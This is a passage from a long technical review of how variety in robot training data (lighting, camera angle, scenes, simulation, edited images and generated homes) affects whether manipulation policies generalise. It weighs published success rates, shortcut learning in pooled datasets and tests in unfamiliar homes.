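where *C* is the total variety of tasks and conditions inside the two datasets, measured in bits. The number of recordings does not appear in the formula. With one task and one brightness per laboratory, *C* is 0 and the score is 1. If each laboratory used four brightness levels equally often, that would add two bits for each, and the score would fall to 0.5.

The fall is partly misleading. If the four bright levels all belong to one laboratory and the four dim levels to the other, brightness still reveals the task every time. The cue becomes unreliable only when the laboratories share some brightness levels or some tasks.

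Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on the score for datasets that overlap, which drops to zero once both datasets contain every task and every condition. The limit is too optimistic because it ignores proportions. Suppose 99% of each laboratory's recordings show its usual task and, independently, 99% are made under its usual light. Both datasets then contain every task and lighting condition, so the limit is zero, but brightness still matches the task in about 98% of recordings. Adding a few recordings of each missing combination may therefore leave the shortcut almost intact.

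### How fragmented the pool is

Xing and colleagues measured these properties in 27 of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a selection that several well-known policies used for training. They took the first image of each recording and used two pretrained networks to turn it into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers. If *d* is the distance between two images on this scale, then

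diversity = 1 / average of exp(−*t* × *d*²),

with the average taken over pairs of images from the same dataset. Identical images have a distance of 0, which gives the lowest possible diversity, 1. The setting *t* controls how close two images must be to count as similar. The separation between datasets, which the paper calls disparity, uses the same formula on pairs of images from different datasets.

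Every robot dataset was far less diverse than the web image collections that researchers use to train vision models. Even DROID was several orders of magnitude less diverse. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since almost every robot image shows an arm and a work surface, while web images show a wide range of subjects. It is more worrying that the robot datasets formed separate clusters on a map of image similarity, while the web collections overlapped. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one dataset.

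A dataset whose images fall into separate clusters does not always produce shortcuts. In the Language Table dataset, occasional changes in lighting split the images into clusters, but the tasks did not change with the lighting. In another dataset, from a Berkeley laboratory, people's activity altered the background over time, and these changes coincided with changes of task, so a policy trained on it could use the background to tell which task was under way. DROID's software guards against this by picking each new task at random from a list for the scene, so a change of light halfway through a session does not coincide with a change of task.

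### Experiments with crossed conditions

To expose a shortcut, researchers can train a policy on some pairings of task and condition, then test it on the opposite pairings. Xing and colleagues did this with simulated tasks from LIBERO. In half of the training data, they paired a range of camera angles with certain bowl positions, and in the other half, they paired different angles with different positions. They then tested the policies with the angles swapped.

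All three policies tested relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded when the ranges of angles were narrow and far apart. Widening each range or moving the two closer together led to some successes. The team chose settings near the point where behaviour changes, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its usual size.

In one case, more variety made things worse. The success of one model, MiniVLA, dropped to zero when the number of camera angles rose from two to ten but each task had its own angle, so the angle alone identified the task.

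π0 was also tested on a real arm with a tissue bag and a snack bag on the table. The robot was trained to move one bag using 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, and to move the other using 20 filmed by the right camera. When the cameras were swapped, it followed the instruction in only 20% of trials. Viewers of the videos gave it an average shortcut score of 0.6, where 1 means that it clearly did the task it had learned from that camera.

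Xing and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **A shared task.** They added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%, even though the two bags still had only one camera each.
- **Synthetic views.** Software generated an approximate view from the other camera for every image. The shortcut score fell to 0.15 and success rose to 55%.

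Each condition had ten trials, so the gap between the remedies could be chance. Adding the shared task also enlarged the dataset, and the paper reports no run with the same number of extra recordings of the original kind. In a separate test with a banana and a watermelon, software swapped the fruits between images, and the shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25.

Whether a policy takes the shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the camera-angle experiment with more models and found that SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0, never took the shortcut. When they replaced its vision-language component with π0's, it became highly prone to the shortcut. They also developed a training method in which a second network is trained to predict the task from the image features alone, while the policy's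 visual part is trained to make that prediction fail. This makes the instruction the more reliable signal, and in many of their tests it eliminated the shortcut without any new recordings.

Ordinary tests can miss the problem because they repeat the pairings in the training data. In *LangForce* (2026), a model given no instructions in training or testing completed 44.6% of its attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. The grocery-picking robots that ignored their instructions had learned the same kind of shortcut. Shortcuts can also come from words. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) found that a familiar noun can trigger the action it accompanied in training even after the verb changes.

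### Which kinds of variety pay off

A laboratory with a limited budget can't vary everything in its data. Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of variety in *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*. They generated datasets in simulation, where they could change one factor and hold the rest fixed. They started with about 500 human demonstrations. Software cut each one into segments, such as reaching for a bowl or pulling a handle, and recorded the movements relative to the object. It then shifted the segments to fit new object positions and rejoined them. This produced about a million demonstrations of more than 3,000 task variations in eight simulated laboratories.

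In most of the simulated experiments, a robot learned its target task from ten demonstrations of that task and 1,000 from elsewhere, a method called co-training. To see which mismatches matter, the researchers made the extra data differ from the target task in one factor at a time. The main test was to open a drawer and put a bowl in it.

Camera position had a large effect. The robot succeeded in 43% of attempts when all the extra data came from the wrong camera position, and in 90% when it came from many positions, none of them the right one. Varying object positions raised success from 27% to 57%. A mismatch in the bowl's colour and pattern hardly mattered, with the robot still succeeding in 93% of attempts. Each figure comes from 30 attempts with the best of ten saved versions of the policy, so the success rates are probably a little high.

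The paper concludes that collectors need not prioritize object textures, but its coffee-making test supports this less clearly. In that test, varied textures in the extra data raised success from 7% to 37% when the target's texture did not match. The researchers kept the lighting constant throughout, so their ranking does not cover lighting.

### What the 70% gain compares

Saxena and colleagues then used a real arm to record 20 demonstrations for each of five tasks and 50 for a sixth. To these they added either all of DROID or a selected part of it. One selection kept every DROID recording that involved the same object. The others kept only those that also had a similar camera position, the same object colour or a similar object position. The table gives the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded.

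| Task | Own data only | All of DROID | Same object | and camera | and colour | and position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve a snack | 5 | 0 | 65 | 70 | 35 | 85 |
| Put a can in a bin | 60 | 0 | 15 | 85 | 65 | 85 |
| Pour beans | 50 | 0 | 35 | 75 | 60 | 65 |
| Wipe a board | 55 | 0 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 65 |
| Put a bowl in an oven | 40 | 0 | 40 | 55 | 40 | 35 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 30 | 0 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 20 |

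According to the paper's summary, selection beats existing training strategies "by up to 70%". The comparison is with co-training on all of DROID, which failed in every attempt. The best selection beat it by 35 to 85 percentage points in the table, so the 70% does not match the largest gap. Comparing selection with training on the robot's own data alone is more useful. Adding DROID recordings that matched the robot's camera position raised average success from 40% to 62.5%, and nearly half of that gain came from the snack task. Choosing recordings by object alone gave an average of 37%, slightly worse than adding none.

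The zeros conflict with the results of Khazatsky and colleagues, who also tested six tasks. They found that adding all of DROID beat the next best method by 22 points in familiar conditions and by 17 points after changes such as new distractors. Both teams used the same type of policy and drew half of each training batch from DROID. But Khazatsky and colleagues had 50 to 150 demonstrations of each task and a larger image network. Neither paper tests whether those differences explain the conflict. Since parts of DROID helped in the second study, the zeros probably reflect difficulty training a small network on such a mixed dataset, rather than a fault in the recordings.

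Khazatsky and colleagues also compared two samples of 7,362 DROID demonstrations, one from 20 scenes and the other drawn at random from the whole dataset. The random sample gave better results under changed conditions. Because the samples were the same size, this is fairly direct evidence that variety of scenes helps.

### What robots gain from other robots' data

The case for pooling depends on transfer, meaning that recordings from one robot improve the performance of another. O'Neill and colleagues tested for transfer in 3,600 trials on six robots. On five small datasets from laboratories with little data of their own, a policy trained on the pool had an average success rate 50% higher than the methods the datasets' creators had developed, and it did better on four of the five datasets.

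For robots with plenty of data, the result of training on the pool depended on the size of the model. On Google's robot, a small model succeeded in 92% of trials when trained only on that robot's data and in 73% when trained on the pool. A model with 55 billion parameters, also trained on the pool, succeeded in 91%.

The large model gained new skills as well. O'Neill and colleagues tested Google's robot on tasks that appeared only in recordings of a different arm, the WidowX. Success rose from 27.3% without the pooled data to 75.8% with it, but fell to 42.8% when they removed the main WidowX dataset from training. Pooling did not improve the model's performance with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, where it scored 62% without the pooled data and 61% with it.

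*EgoX* (2026) is more encouraging on that point. Pretraining on recordings of people and several robots raised average task progress by 0.12 in familiar conditions and 0.23 in unfamiliar ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pretraining data included the target robot doing other tasks, so not all of the gain came from other robots.

Pooled data can also make a robot perform worse than it would with only its own data, which researchers call negative transfer. *HEX* (2026) reports that a humanoid trained from scratch moved a basket from a bed to a table in 53.3% of attempts. Pretraining on 10–20% of a multi-robot dataset lowered the success rate to zero, while the best full mixture raised it to 86.7%. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), pooling helped four-legged robots, which supplied most of the data, but two-legged robots did much worse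 when many of the recordings showed poor performance. The harm disappeared with expert recordings.

The evidence for transfer is weaker than the number of papers suggests. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers. In 145 of them, the comparison isolated what had been transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much results varied. They found no independent replications.

Matching recordings across robots may work better than collecting more recordings. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) found that, for robots with little data of their own, matched demonstrations transferred significantly better than a more diverse collection, especially between robots with different grippers. Matched demonstrations give a policy the same kind of link as the third object that Xing and colleagues filmed from both cameras.

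## Choosing what to vary when recording or generating robot data

Recording every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Five factors with five values each, such as five lamps, five tabletops, five table heights, five cups and five cup positions, give 5⁵ = 3,125 scenes. At ten one-minute demonstrations per scene, a person would spend about 520 hours steering the robot through a single task, not counting time to rearrange the scenes. Changing one factor at a time from a starting scene includes every value at least once in only 21 scenes, the starting scene plus four for each factor. Pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from different factors occurs together in at least one scene, requires a number of scenes between these two.

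Whether 21 scenes are enough depends on the policy. A policy trained with a red cup on a low table and a white cup on a high one may or may not succeed with a red cup on the high table. Researchers call success on such new pairings compositional generalisation.

### Recording each value without every combination

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared several ways of choosing scenes. They measured effort by how often somebody has to change a factor. Three of their strategies include every value but few of the combinations:

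- **L** changes one factor at a time and restores the starting scene before moving on to the next factor. No scene differs from the starting one in more than one way.
- **Stair** also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes. If the table is already high, it stays high when the tabletop changes.
- **Diagonal** changes every factor at once, always to unused values. In the example above it needs only five scenes, but each new scene takes five changes.

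The first tests used Factor World, the simulator that Xie and colleagues built. With two factors of ten values each, all three strategies needed only 20 changes to come close to the results of recording all 100 pairs. With five factors varying, only Stair clearly beat choosing combinations at random. It was also the only one to improve substantially when the number of demonstrations rose from 500 to 1,000.

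A real arm then had to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. Five factors had four values each, which makes 1,024 combinations: the fork, its position, the container, the table height and the table surface. The team recorded ten demonstrations for each of 16 combinations. For every pair of factors, they tested nine combinations that the L recordings did not contain.

A policy trained on the L recordings and BridgeData V2, a large existing collection of robot demonstrations, succeeded in 59 of the 90 tests. It succeeded in 28 when trained without BridgeData V2, and in 22 when trained with BridgeData V2 but with new recordings from the starting scene only. The higher success rate evidently required both the older data and deliberate variation in the new data.

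Some pairs of factors combined much better than others. A new fork on a new table surface worked in 8 of 9 tests, while a new fork position at a new table height worked in only 2. Position and height both affect where the gripper must go, so combining them requires a grasp the robot has never practised. Gao and colleagues conclude that pairs generally combine best when at least one factor is visual, meaning it changes the camera image but hardly affects the motion.

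Their counts support this only weakly. Pairs that included the table surface, the only purely visual factor in this test, succeeded in 23 of 36 cases (64%), compared with 36 of 54 (67%) for the other pairs. More clearly, the type of fork combined well with every other factor, succeeding in 32 of 36 cases, probably because the robot could grasp all the forks in much the same way. Among pairs without the fork type, those that included the surface did slightly better, succeeding in 15 of 27 cases against 12 of 27.

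The failures with position and height are still a good reason to record more combinations of factors that alter the motion. In the example with 3,125 scenes, a team could record all 25 combinations of cup position and table height and vary the other three factors one at a time, which would take 37 scenes.

The team also tested the policies in two new kitchens. When the training data included BridgeData V2, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, the L policy in 24, and the policy trained on unvaried recordings in 1. Without BridgeData V2, the Stair policy failed every trial and the L policy succeeded in 11.

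Varying some factors can also make a policy worse at handling others. When trained without BridgeData V2, the Stair and L policies each succeeded in 9 of 15 trials with unfamiliar distractors, while the policy trained on unvaried scenes succeeded in all 15. Gao and colleagues suspect that the varied recordings introduced accidental patterns, like the link between brightness and task in the two-laboratory example. When BridgeData V2 was added to the training data, both policies succeeded in all 15 trials.

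### Eighty demonstrations and a white floor

In *SEVO*, Fang, Zhuang and Miao (2026) tested deliberate variation on cheap robots. The task was to pick up a transparent water bottle and set it aside, which is hard to learn from images because the bottle blends into the background. The main robot was a small wheeled vehicle with a low-cost arm and two cameras fixed to its body. A second robot, built on an IKEA cart, had three cameras in different positions. The researchers trained a small policy called ACT on 80 demonstrations and SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model, on 120.

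All the recordings come from one room with a dark floor. The bottle stayed in nearly the same place and the arm repeated the same motion while the operator changed the surroundings. The backdrop was bright or dark, the room lights were on or off, random objects lay about, and people walked through the scene. In some recordings there was no bottle and the arm stayed still.

The full system also has a red lamp on the robot, which gives the bottle consistent reflections, and detection software that tints the bottle yellow in the camera image. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the main robot succeeded, averaged over the training room and new rooms with similar floors. Each condition had 100 trials.

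| Yellow tint | Red lamp | Varied recordings | ACT | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90 | 79 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 87 | 76 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 84 | 71 |
| Yes | No | No | 75 | 61 |
| No | Yes | No | 66 | 53 |
| No | No | No | 63 | 51 |

Without the yellow tint, varied recordings added 21 points for ACT and 23 for SmolVLA. With the tint, they added 9 and 10. The smaller gains make sense because the tint already makes the bottle stand out against any background. The paper credits varied backgrounds, but this test switched the whole recording protocol on or off, so it cannot separate the effect of backgrounds from that of lighting and distractors. The 63% in the bottom row for ACT is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports 75% in the training room and 30% in similar new rooms without the system, which average 52.5%.

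With the full system, ACT succeeded in 95% of trials in the training room, 85% in new rooms with dark floors, and 10% in a laboratory with a bright white floor. SmolVLA's success rates in the same three settings were 83%, 75% and 5%. The training data included bright backdrops but only dark floors, and training on bright backdrops did not prepare the models for a bright floor.

The researchers then recorded 80 demonstrations in the white-floored laboratory and trained a separate policy on them. That policy grasped the bottle there, though the paper gives no success rate. This suggests that the cameras could see the bottle well enough and that the first policy lacked suitable examples. Fang, Zhuang and Miao expect that adding bright floors to the original recordings would close the gap. That is likely, but they did not test a single policy trained on both floors.

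A task this narrow helps isolate the effect of appearance, because almost nothing else changed. The results show that a few dozen recordings from one room can prepare a robot for other rooms, and that a single missing floor tone can undo the benefit. They give little idea of how much data a robot would need to handle many objects at different positions and heights, where the fork experiment found the worst failures.

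Even the advice on cameras may not apply to every task. In *LIBERO-Plus*, a wrist camera made a policy more robust to changed light. In the bottle task, adding one lowered ACT's success rate from 90% to 86% and SmolVLA's from 79% to 12%. Close to the bottle, the wrist camera captured little except plastic and red reflections.

### Changing only the light

Lighting is hard to vary in a controlled way because daylight changes during a recording session and another laboratory cannot easily recreate the same lamps and shadows. For *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore built a curtained enclosure about two metres long, containing a robot arm, a table and eight bulbs whose colour and brightness they could set individually.

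A person guides the arm through a task once. The robot then repeats the motion under each lighting condition, running it backwards in between to reset the objects. Small slips can add up, so someone has to check that the recordings still match. The dataset has 2,800 real recordings, 200 for each of 14 conditions. They contain colour and depth images from two cameras, joint positions, wrist forces, lamp settings and object positions.

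Each kind of lighting change has its own task:

- **Colour.** The robot stacks a red, a green and a blue cube. A cube can almost disappear when the light matches its colour.
- **Direction.** The robot hangs a dark ring on a branched stand, and both cast shadows that move with the light.
- **Intensity.** The robot picks out three silver objects, with matte, glossy and metallic finishes, from among black distractors. The light ranges from 140 to 1,400 lux.

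Further lighting conditions can come from arithmetic, because light from separate lamps adds up. If *I*₁ is the image under one lamp and *I*₂ the image under another, then

*I* = λ*I*₁ + (1 − λ)*I*₂

is the image with both lamps on, dimmed to the fractions λ and 1 − λ. This holds for raw sensor values, which are proportional to the light received. It fails for ordinary image files, which compress the brightness scale. By stepping λ in hundredths, Jin and colleagues generated 196,000 more recordings without moving the arm.

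For each of three tasks, one policy was trained on synthesised light and another on real recordings of the same light, and each was then run 20 times under that light. The policies trained on synthesised data succeeded 13, 16 and 5 times, and those trained on real data succeeded 14, 19 and 7 times. Those differences could be chance, but the real data did better on all three tasks. The method can only mix the lamps in the recordings. A blend of a left and a right lamp casts two faint shadows, whereas a real lamp halfway between them would cast one shadow in a different place.

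In another experiment, the researchers trained policies under one light and tested them under others. The cube-stacking policy, trained in purple light, finished the stack in 70% of trials under that light. Its success fell to 40% when they halved the blue part of the light, 20% when they halved the overall brightness and 10% when they halved the brightness of only the lamps on the right. Most failures began with the gripper closing in the wrong place. For the red cube, the average position error rose from about 12 mm to 25 mm in dimmer light and 27 mm when the light's direction changed.

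With 20 trials per condition, the ranking of the three changes is uncertain, but the colour change caused the most consistent drop across all three tasks. These tests measure how much a policy's performance falls under lighting missing from its training data, but not how much of that performance would be recovered by training under more varied lighting.

### Randomised simulation

A simulator can change the lamps, furniture and cameras before every demonstration without anyone moving them. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes 1.7 million simulated demonstrations made this way, using a library of more than 200,000 generated indoor scenes. The software randomised the number, position, colour and brightness of the lamps, the surface materials, the camera positions, and physical properties such as friction. A planning program generated the motions, so no person had to control the robot.

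The resulting policy, MolmoBot, was trained without any real robot recordings. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place trials across four settings, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, which was trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data. A policy with the older π0 design reached 46.5% after training on simulated data, so a large part of MolmoBot's lead comes from its model.

To see which kinds of variety mattered, the researchers trained further policies on a picking task. More demonstrations helped. More types of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot, and more simulated homes made little difference in either setting. Each real-robot result is based on only 30 trials. Every home also contained several rooms, so even the smaller sets of homes may have had enough variety for picking.

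Other results with simulated demonstrations vary widely:

- *Zero-HLM* (2026) reports real humanoid tests on three tasks. With 100 demonstrations per task, simulated data gave 43.3% success and real data 46.7%. With 800 simulated demonstrations, success rose to 66.7%.
- *SimFoundry* (2026) reports 99% success at putting a pot on a stove and 100% at stacking dishes on real robots. On a harder task, storing a marker, a policy trained on one simulated scene never succeeded in new layouts. Adding varied versions of the scene raised success to 16%.
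- *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average of 35% over four real tasks, from about 800 simulated demonstrations of each.
- *AffordSim* (2026) reports 25% for the best of five policies, also over four real tasks. Placing a banana on a plate worked in 40% of trials and hanging a mug on a rack in 10%.

The *Zero-HLM* figures suggest that a simulated demonstration can be nearly as useful as a real one, and that the main advantage of simulation is quantity. Scores measured in simulation are less dependable. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on a real arm, but all five scored higher in simulation.

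Simulators are most accurate for geometry, such as the positions of objects, cameras and lamps. Realistic reflections also require accurate material properties, which Jin and colleagues note that simulated objects for robotics rarely have. Transparent bottles are especially hard to simulate. Contact is also difficult, and *MolmoB0T* leaves out soft objects and tasks that depend heavily on contact forces. In its real door tests, the robot opened the door in 2 of 9 trials, although hardware faults contributed to the failures.

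### Edited images

Another approach keeps the recorded actions from real demonstrations and changes only the images, much as car developers add synthetic fog to clear-weather images. *RoboAug* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the background. A person draws boxes around the important objects in one image per task. Software then finds those objects and the robot arm in the other recordings, cuts them out and pastes them onto backgrounds from an image generator.

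The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations for each of 15 tasks, with five tasks on each of three robots, and generated 250 more per task. They tested ACT with unfamiliar backgrounds, distractors and lighting all at once. Average success rose from 9% to 47% on the first robot, from 16% to 60% on the second and from 19% to 67% on the third.

The new backgrounds account for only part of these gains. RoboAug also adds a training objective that encourages the policy to represent an object the same way whatever surrounds it. On two tasks, the success rate was 15% with neither addition, 33% with the objective alone, 55% with the backgrounds alone and 68% with both. Perfect outlines for the cut-outs would have raised it to 75%.

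Pasting preserves the objects' colour and shape exactly but can't relight them. An object keeps the highlights from the original lamp and loses any shadow it cast on the old tabletop. RoboAug doesn't generate new lighting or distractors, but its policies still coped better with both, which fits the finding by Peng and colleagues that training on edited backgrounds also improved robustness to light. On one task, opening a pot and putting corn inside, RoboAug succeeded in 75% of trials across 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions, compared with 30% for an earlier image-editing method.

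Edits like these also can't change anything that requires a different motion. If software raised the table in the picture but kept the recorded action, the robot would learn to reach too low. New object positions, table heights and friction therefore need new demonstrations, or a simulator that recalculates the motion.

Adding too much edited data can lower performance. In tests on a bowl-stacking task, three to eight generated recordings for each real one worked well, but performance fell quickly with more than 15. The generated backgrounds also have gaps. Of the 500 surface descriptions Wang and colleagues used, 58% were wood, 35% stone and 7% composite materials. None were cloth, though a new tablecloth had lowered scores in the grocery experiment by Vo and colleagues.

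### Generated homes

A household robot may have to move between rooms, which a tabletop scene doesn't test. In June 2026 a group including the start-up Ace Robotics announced Kairos-HomeWorld, which generates a complete furnished home from a short written description. The company said the system would help in "accelerating real-world robot training" (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese researchers tackle AI training bottleneck for household robots*).

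In *HomeWorld*, Li, Ju and colleagues (2026) collected about 300,000 real floor plans from property listings and used them to train a language model that draws new ones. An image generator proposes furniture for each room, and other software turns the proposals into three-dimensional objects and corrects collisions and blocked doorways. The last stage adds small items to tables, desks and shelves. On average, a generated home contains more than 15 objects that a robot could move.

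The system varies room layout, furniture and clutter much more than lighting. Fixed rules put a main lamp near the centre of each ceiling and add secondary lamps, and the final settings come from templates chosen to keep the images consistent. A robot trained only in these homes might see many kitchens but few unusual shadows. A model estimates each object's material and density from its appearance, and the system uses those estimates to calculate the object's weight.

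Li and colleagues found that all the rooms were connected in 87.7% of their generated floor plans, compared with 72.6% for an older generator, and that 30 people preferred the furnished homes to those of three other systems. The researchers did not test robots trained in these homes, so the results don't show whether the homes would help a real robot learn to work better.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboHome*, rate HomeWorld as only partly ready for simulation and mark it as not supporting interactive jointed objects, such as doors and drawers that open. They present a rival system, but the lack of such objects matters for any robot that has to open a cupboard. Their own library has more than 20,000 homes, with furniture at its original size and hinged parts that move. The software also checks that a robot of a given width can get from the entrance to every room. They trained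 policies on demonstrations from these homes but tested them only in simulation.

Neither system therefore has a measured gain on a real robot. The nearest evidence is from *MolmoB0T*, where adding more generated homes made little difference to picking up objects. The result might differ for a task that crosses several rooms, such as fetching a cup from the kitchen, because the layout would affect the robot's route.

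## Household robots tested in homes they had never entered

A household robot will usually start work in a home that its developers never recorded. Several teams have therefore run zero-shot tests, in which a robot works in a place or with objects absent from its training data, though it may have trained on the task. A new home changes the light, floor, furniture and clutter all at once, so the test can't show which of them caused a failure. But it is closer to what a buyer would experience than a laboratory test that changes one factor.

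### More places or more demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes an early attempt to measure how many places a robot needs to learn from. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. They recorded the demonstrations using a hand-held gripper with a camera, so they didn't have to move a robot to each new place.

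The team studied two tasks in detail. In one, the robot picked up a bottle, tilted it over a mug and set it on a coaster. In the other, it placed a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. For each task, the team recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments. They then trained 21 policies on different portions of the data, using from 1 to 32 environments and from one thirty-second to all of the demonstrations from each.

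The team tested each policy five times in each of eight new environments. They shuffled the policies at each starting position so the testers would not know which one they were scoring. Each step of the task earned up to three points, and the final score was the share of possible points earned, from 0 to 1.

Adding environments raised the score even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Adding demonstrations within each environment helped at first, but using all of them was hardly better than using half. For tasks of this difficulty, the researchers recommend about 50 demonstrations per environment, with a different object in each environment. With 16 environments, recording several objects in each instead of one made almost no difference.

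The improvement roughly followed a power law. If *N* is the number of training environments, each with its own object, then

1 − score = *β* × *N*^(−*α*),

where *β* and *α* are constants fitted to the results. Under this rule, each doubling of *N* removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. For the mouse task, a policy trained on 32 environments scored 0.933, and the researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. Together these figures imply that each doubling removes about 30% of the shortfall.

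The fit is based on six points, none above 32 environments, and the researchers did not test the prediction. The formula also allows the shortfall to shrink to almost nothing, which can't be right if some homes are too dark for the camera.

The team then trained policies for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, using 50 demonstrations from each of 32 environments. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. Across all four tasks, success rates in the eight new environments ranged from 85% to 92.5%. Each rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points because it is based on 40 trials. The tasks were also simpler than their names suggest, since the bottle stayed capped and the towel was already folded and needed only one more fold.

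The 32 environments were enough for the policy to work in new rooms only because its image encoder had already been trained on a large collection of images unrelated to robots. With an encoder of the same size trained from scratch on the robot data, the policy scored 0.03 on the pouring task, compared with 0.90 with the pretrained encoder.

The recording method also works better in some rooms than in others. The gripper tracks its position using images from its camera, and tracking can fail in dark areas or in front of blank walls. The researchers advise choosing places with plenty of visual detail, or adding objects and textured surfaces. Dim, bare rooms are therefore likely to be scarce in such data, however many homes the collectors visit. *RDT2*, a later project, used a hand-held device to collect over 10,000 hours of demonstrations. At that scale, it would be worth checking how many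 dark rooms the recordings contain.

### A hundred environments and several other sources

In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model for robot jobs that can take 10 to 15 minutes, such as clearing a kitchen or bedroom. Given camera images and a request such as "clean the bedroom", the model first generates a short instruction, such as "pick up the pillow". It then follows that instruction by outputting 50 commands for the robot's joints, covering the next second.

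The two stages can use different training data. The model learns movement from recordings of other robots, and web pictures with captions and questions help it to recognise objects. Some examples pair an image of a room with a sensible next step. In others, a person talks the robot through a job. Only the roughly 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes match both the robot and its work.

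To measure how much variety the mobile-robot data needed, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on different numbers of environments. They compared these with a model that was also trained on data from the test environment. If a version without that data fails as often as the model with it, the difficulty of the task is probably the cause, but if only the version without it fails, the unfamiliar room is the more likely cause.

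Performance rose steadily with the number of training environments. At about 100, the model did roughly as well as the one trained in the test environment. That count covers only the places where the mobile robots collected data. Every version was also trained on the other data sources, including recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, so the result doesn't show that 100 homes are enough on their own.

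A second experiment removed the other sources one at a time. In one test, the robot attempted ordinary cleaning jobs. In another, it had to put requested objects into a drawer, all of kinds missing from the training data. The table gives the success rate for individual steps, such as putting one object in its proper place.

| Training data | Cleaning jobs | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83 | 94 |
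| No web data | 82 | 74 |
| No data from the older π0 collection of other robots | 67 | 49 |
| No data from stationary robots in other homes | 57 | 31 |

Web data hardly affected results in the ordinary cleaning test but added 20 points in the test with unfamiliar objects. The recordings from robots in other homes mattered most in both tests, even though those robots couldn't drive around a room. Without these recordings, the robot acted on the right instruction in only 33% of cases with unfamiliar objects, compared with 94% for the full model. It succeeded in 31% of cases, almost as often as it acted on the right instruction, so most of the loss seems to have come from choosing the wrong object or action, and little from clumsy handling.

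Removing a source also makes the dataset smaller, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of homes from that of the number of examples. The 2024 experiments separated the two effects, and variety mattered more than the number of examples. Together, the results suggest that a robot can learn a good deal about unfamiliar homes from a different robot's recordings.

The company's own tests may overstate the model's ability. In the MolmoBot comparison, where another team used its own robot and scenes, π0.5 succeeded in fewer than half of its trials. The two results are compatible, but they show that a success rate measured in one setup is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

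The successor model, π0.7, appeared in April 2026. Besides naming the task, its prompts can include detailed wording, generated pictures of what the scene should look like after the next step, and notes about the recording. These additions specify how to do the task, which makes it easier to train the model on many kinds of recordings. They may also reduce the need to infer the task from the look of a room, the shortcut seen with pooled datasets.

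π0.7 can follow instructions in unfamiliar places, including jobs with several steps that involve kitchen appliances. It also enabled a robot to fold laundry without training on that task with that robot. This extends zero-shot testing from new homes to new pairings of robot and task. It is a different achievement from a high success rate across many homes, which needs a larger count of trials.

### Thirty rented homes

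Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran such a count in September 2026. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that the company had "rented 30 homes in the Bay Area" (Adcock, 2026) to test its new model, Helix 2.5. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed, all of which require it to walk, find things and use both hands.

According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of Figure's write-up, each job had 140 trials, and a second policy without pretraining on human behaviour was given the same test.

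| Job | What the robot had to finish | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
| Towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
| Bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head, duvet spread | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |
| Total of 420 | | 35 (8%) | 237 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, as do press reports such as Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026), but the counts in Figure's chart come to 8.3%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

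Trials earned no partial credit, so a folded towel left outside the basket counted as a failure. So did any trial in which a person stepped in for safety. The robot had up to a minute for each toy, three minutes for each towel, and a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels without controlling how they creased, and messed up the bed.

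The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr) reports in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) that the evaluation was blind. The people judging a trial were not told which policy produced it, to keep their preferences from influencing the score. The results were so far apart that a judge could often have guessed the policy, but the rules left little room for favouritism, since a toy is either in the basket or not.

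The 56% figure comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which makes a robot look worse than scoring individual steps would. If a robot has the same independent chance of success with each toy, that chance must be about 94% for it to clear all 14 toys in 40% of trials. At 83%, the rate for π0.5 with objects in cleaning jobs, it would clear all 14 only about 7% of the time. The jobs and robots differ, so this doesn't rank the two models, but it shows why their headline figures are not comparable.

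### What was new to the robot

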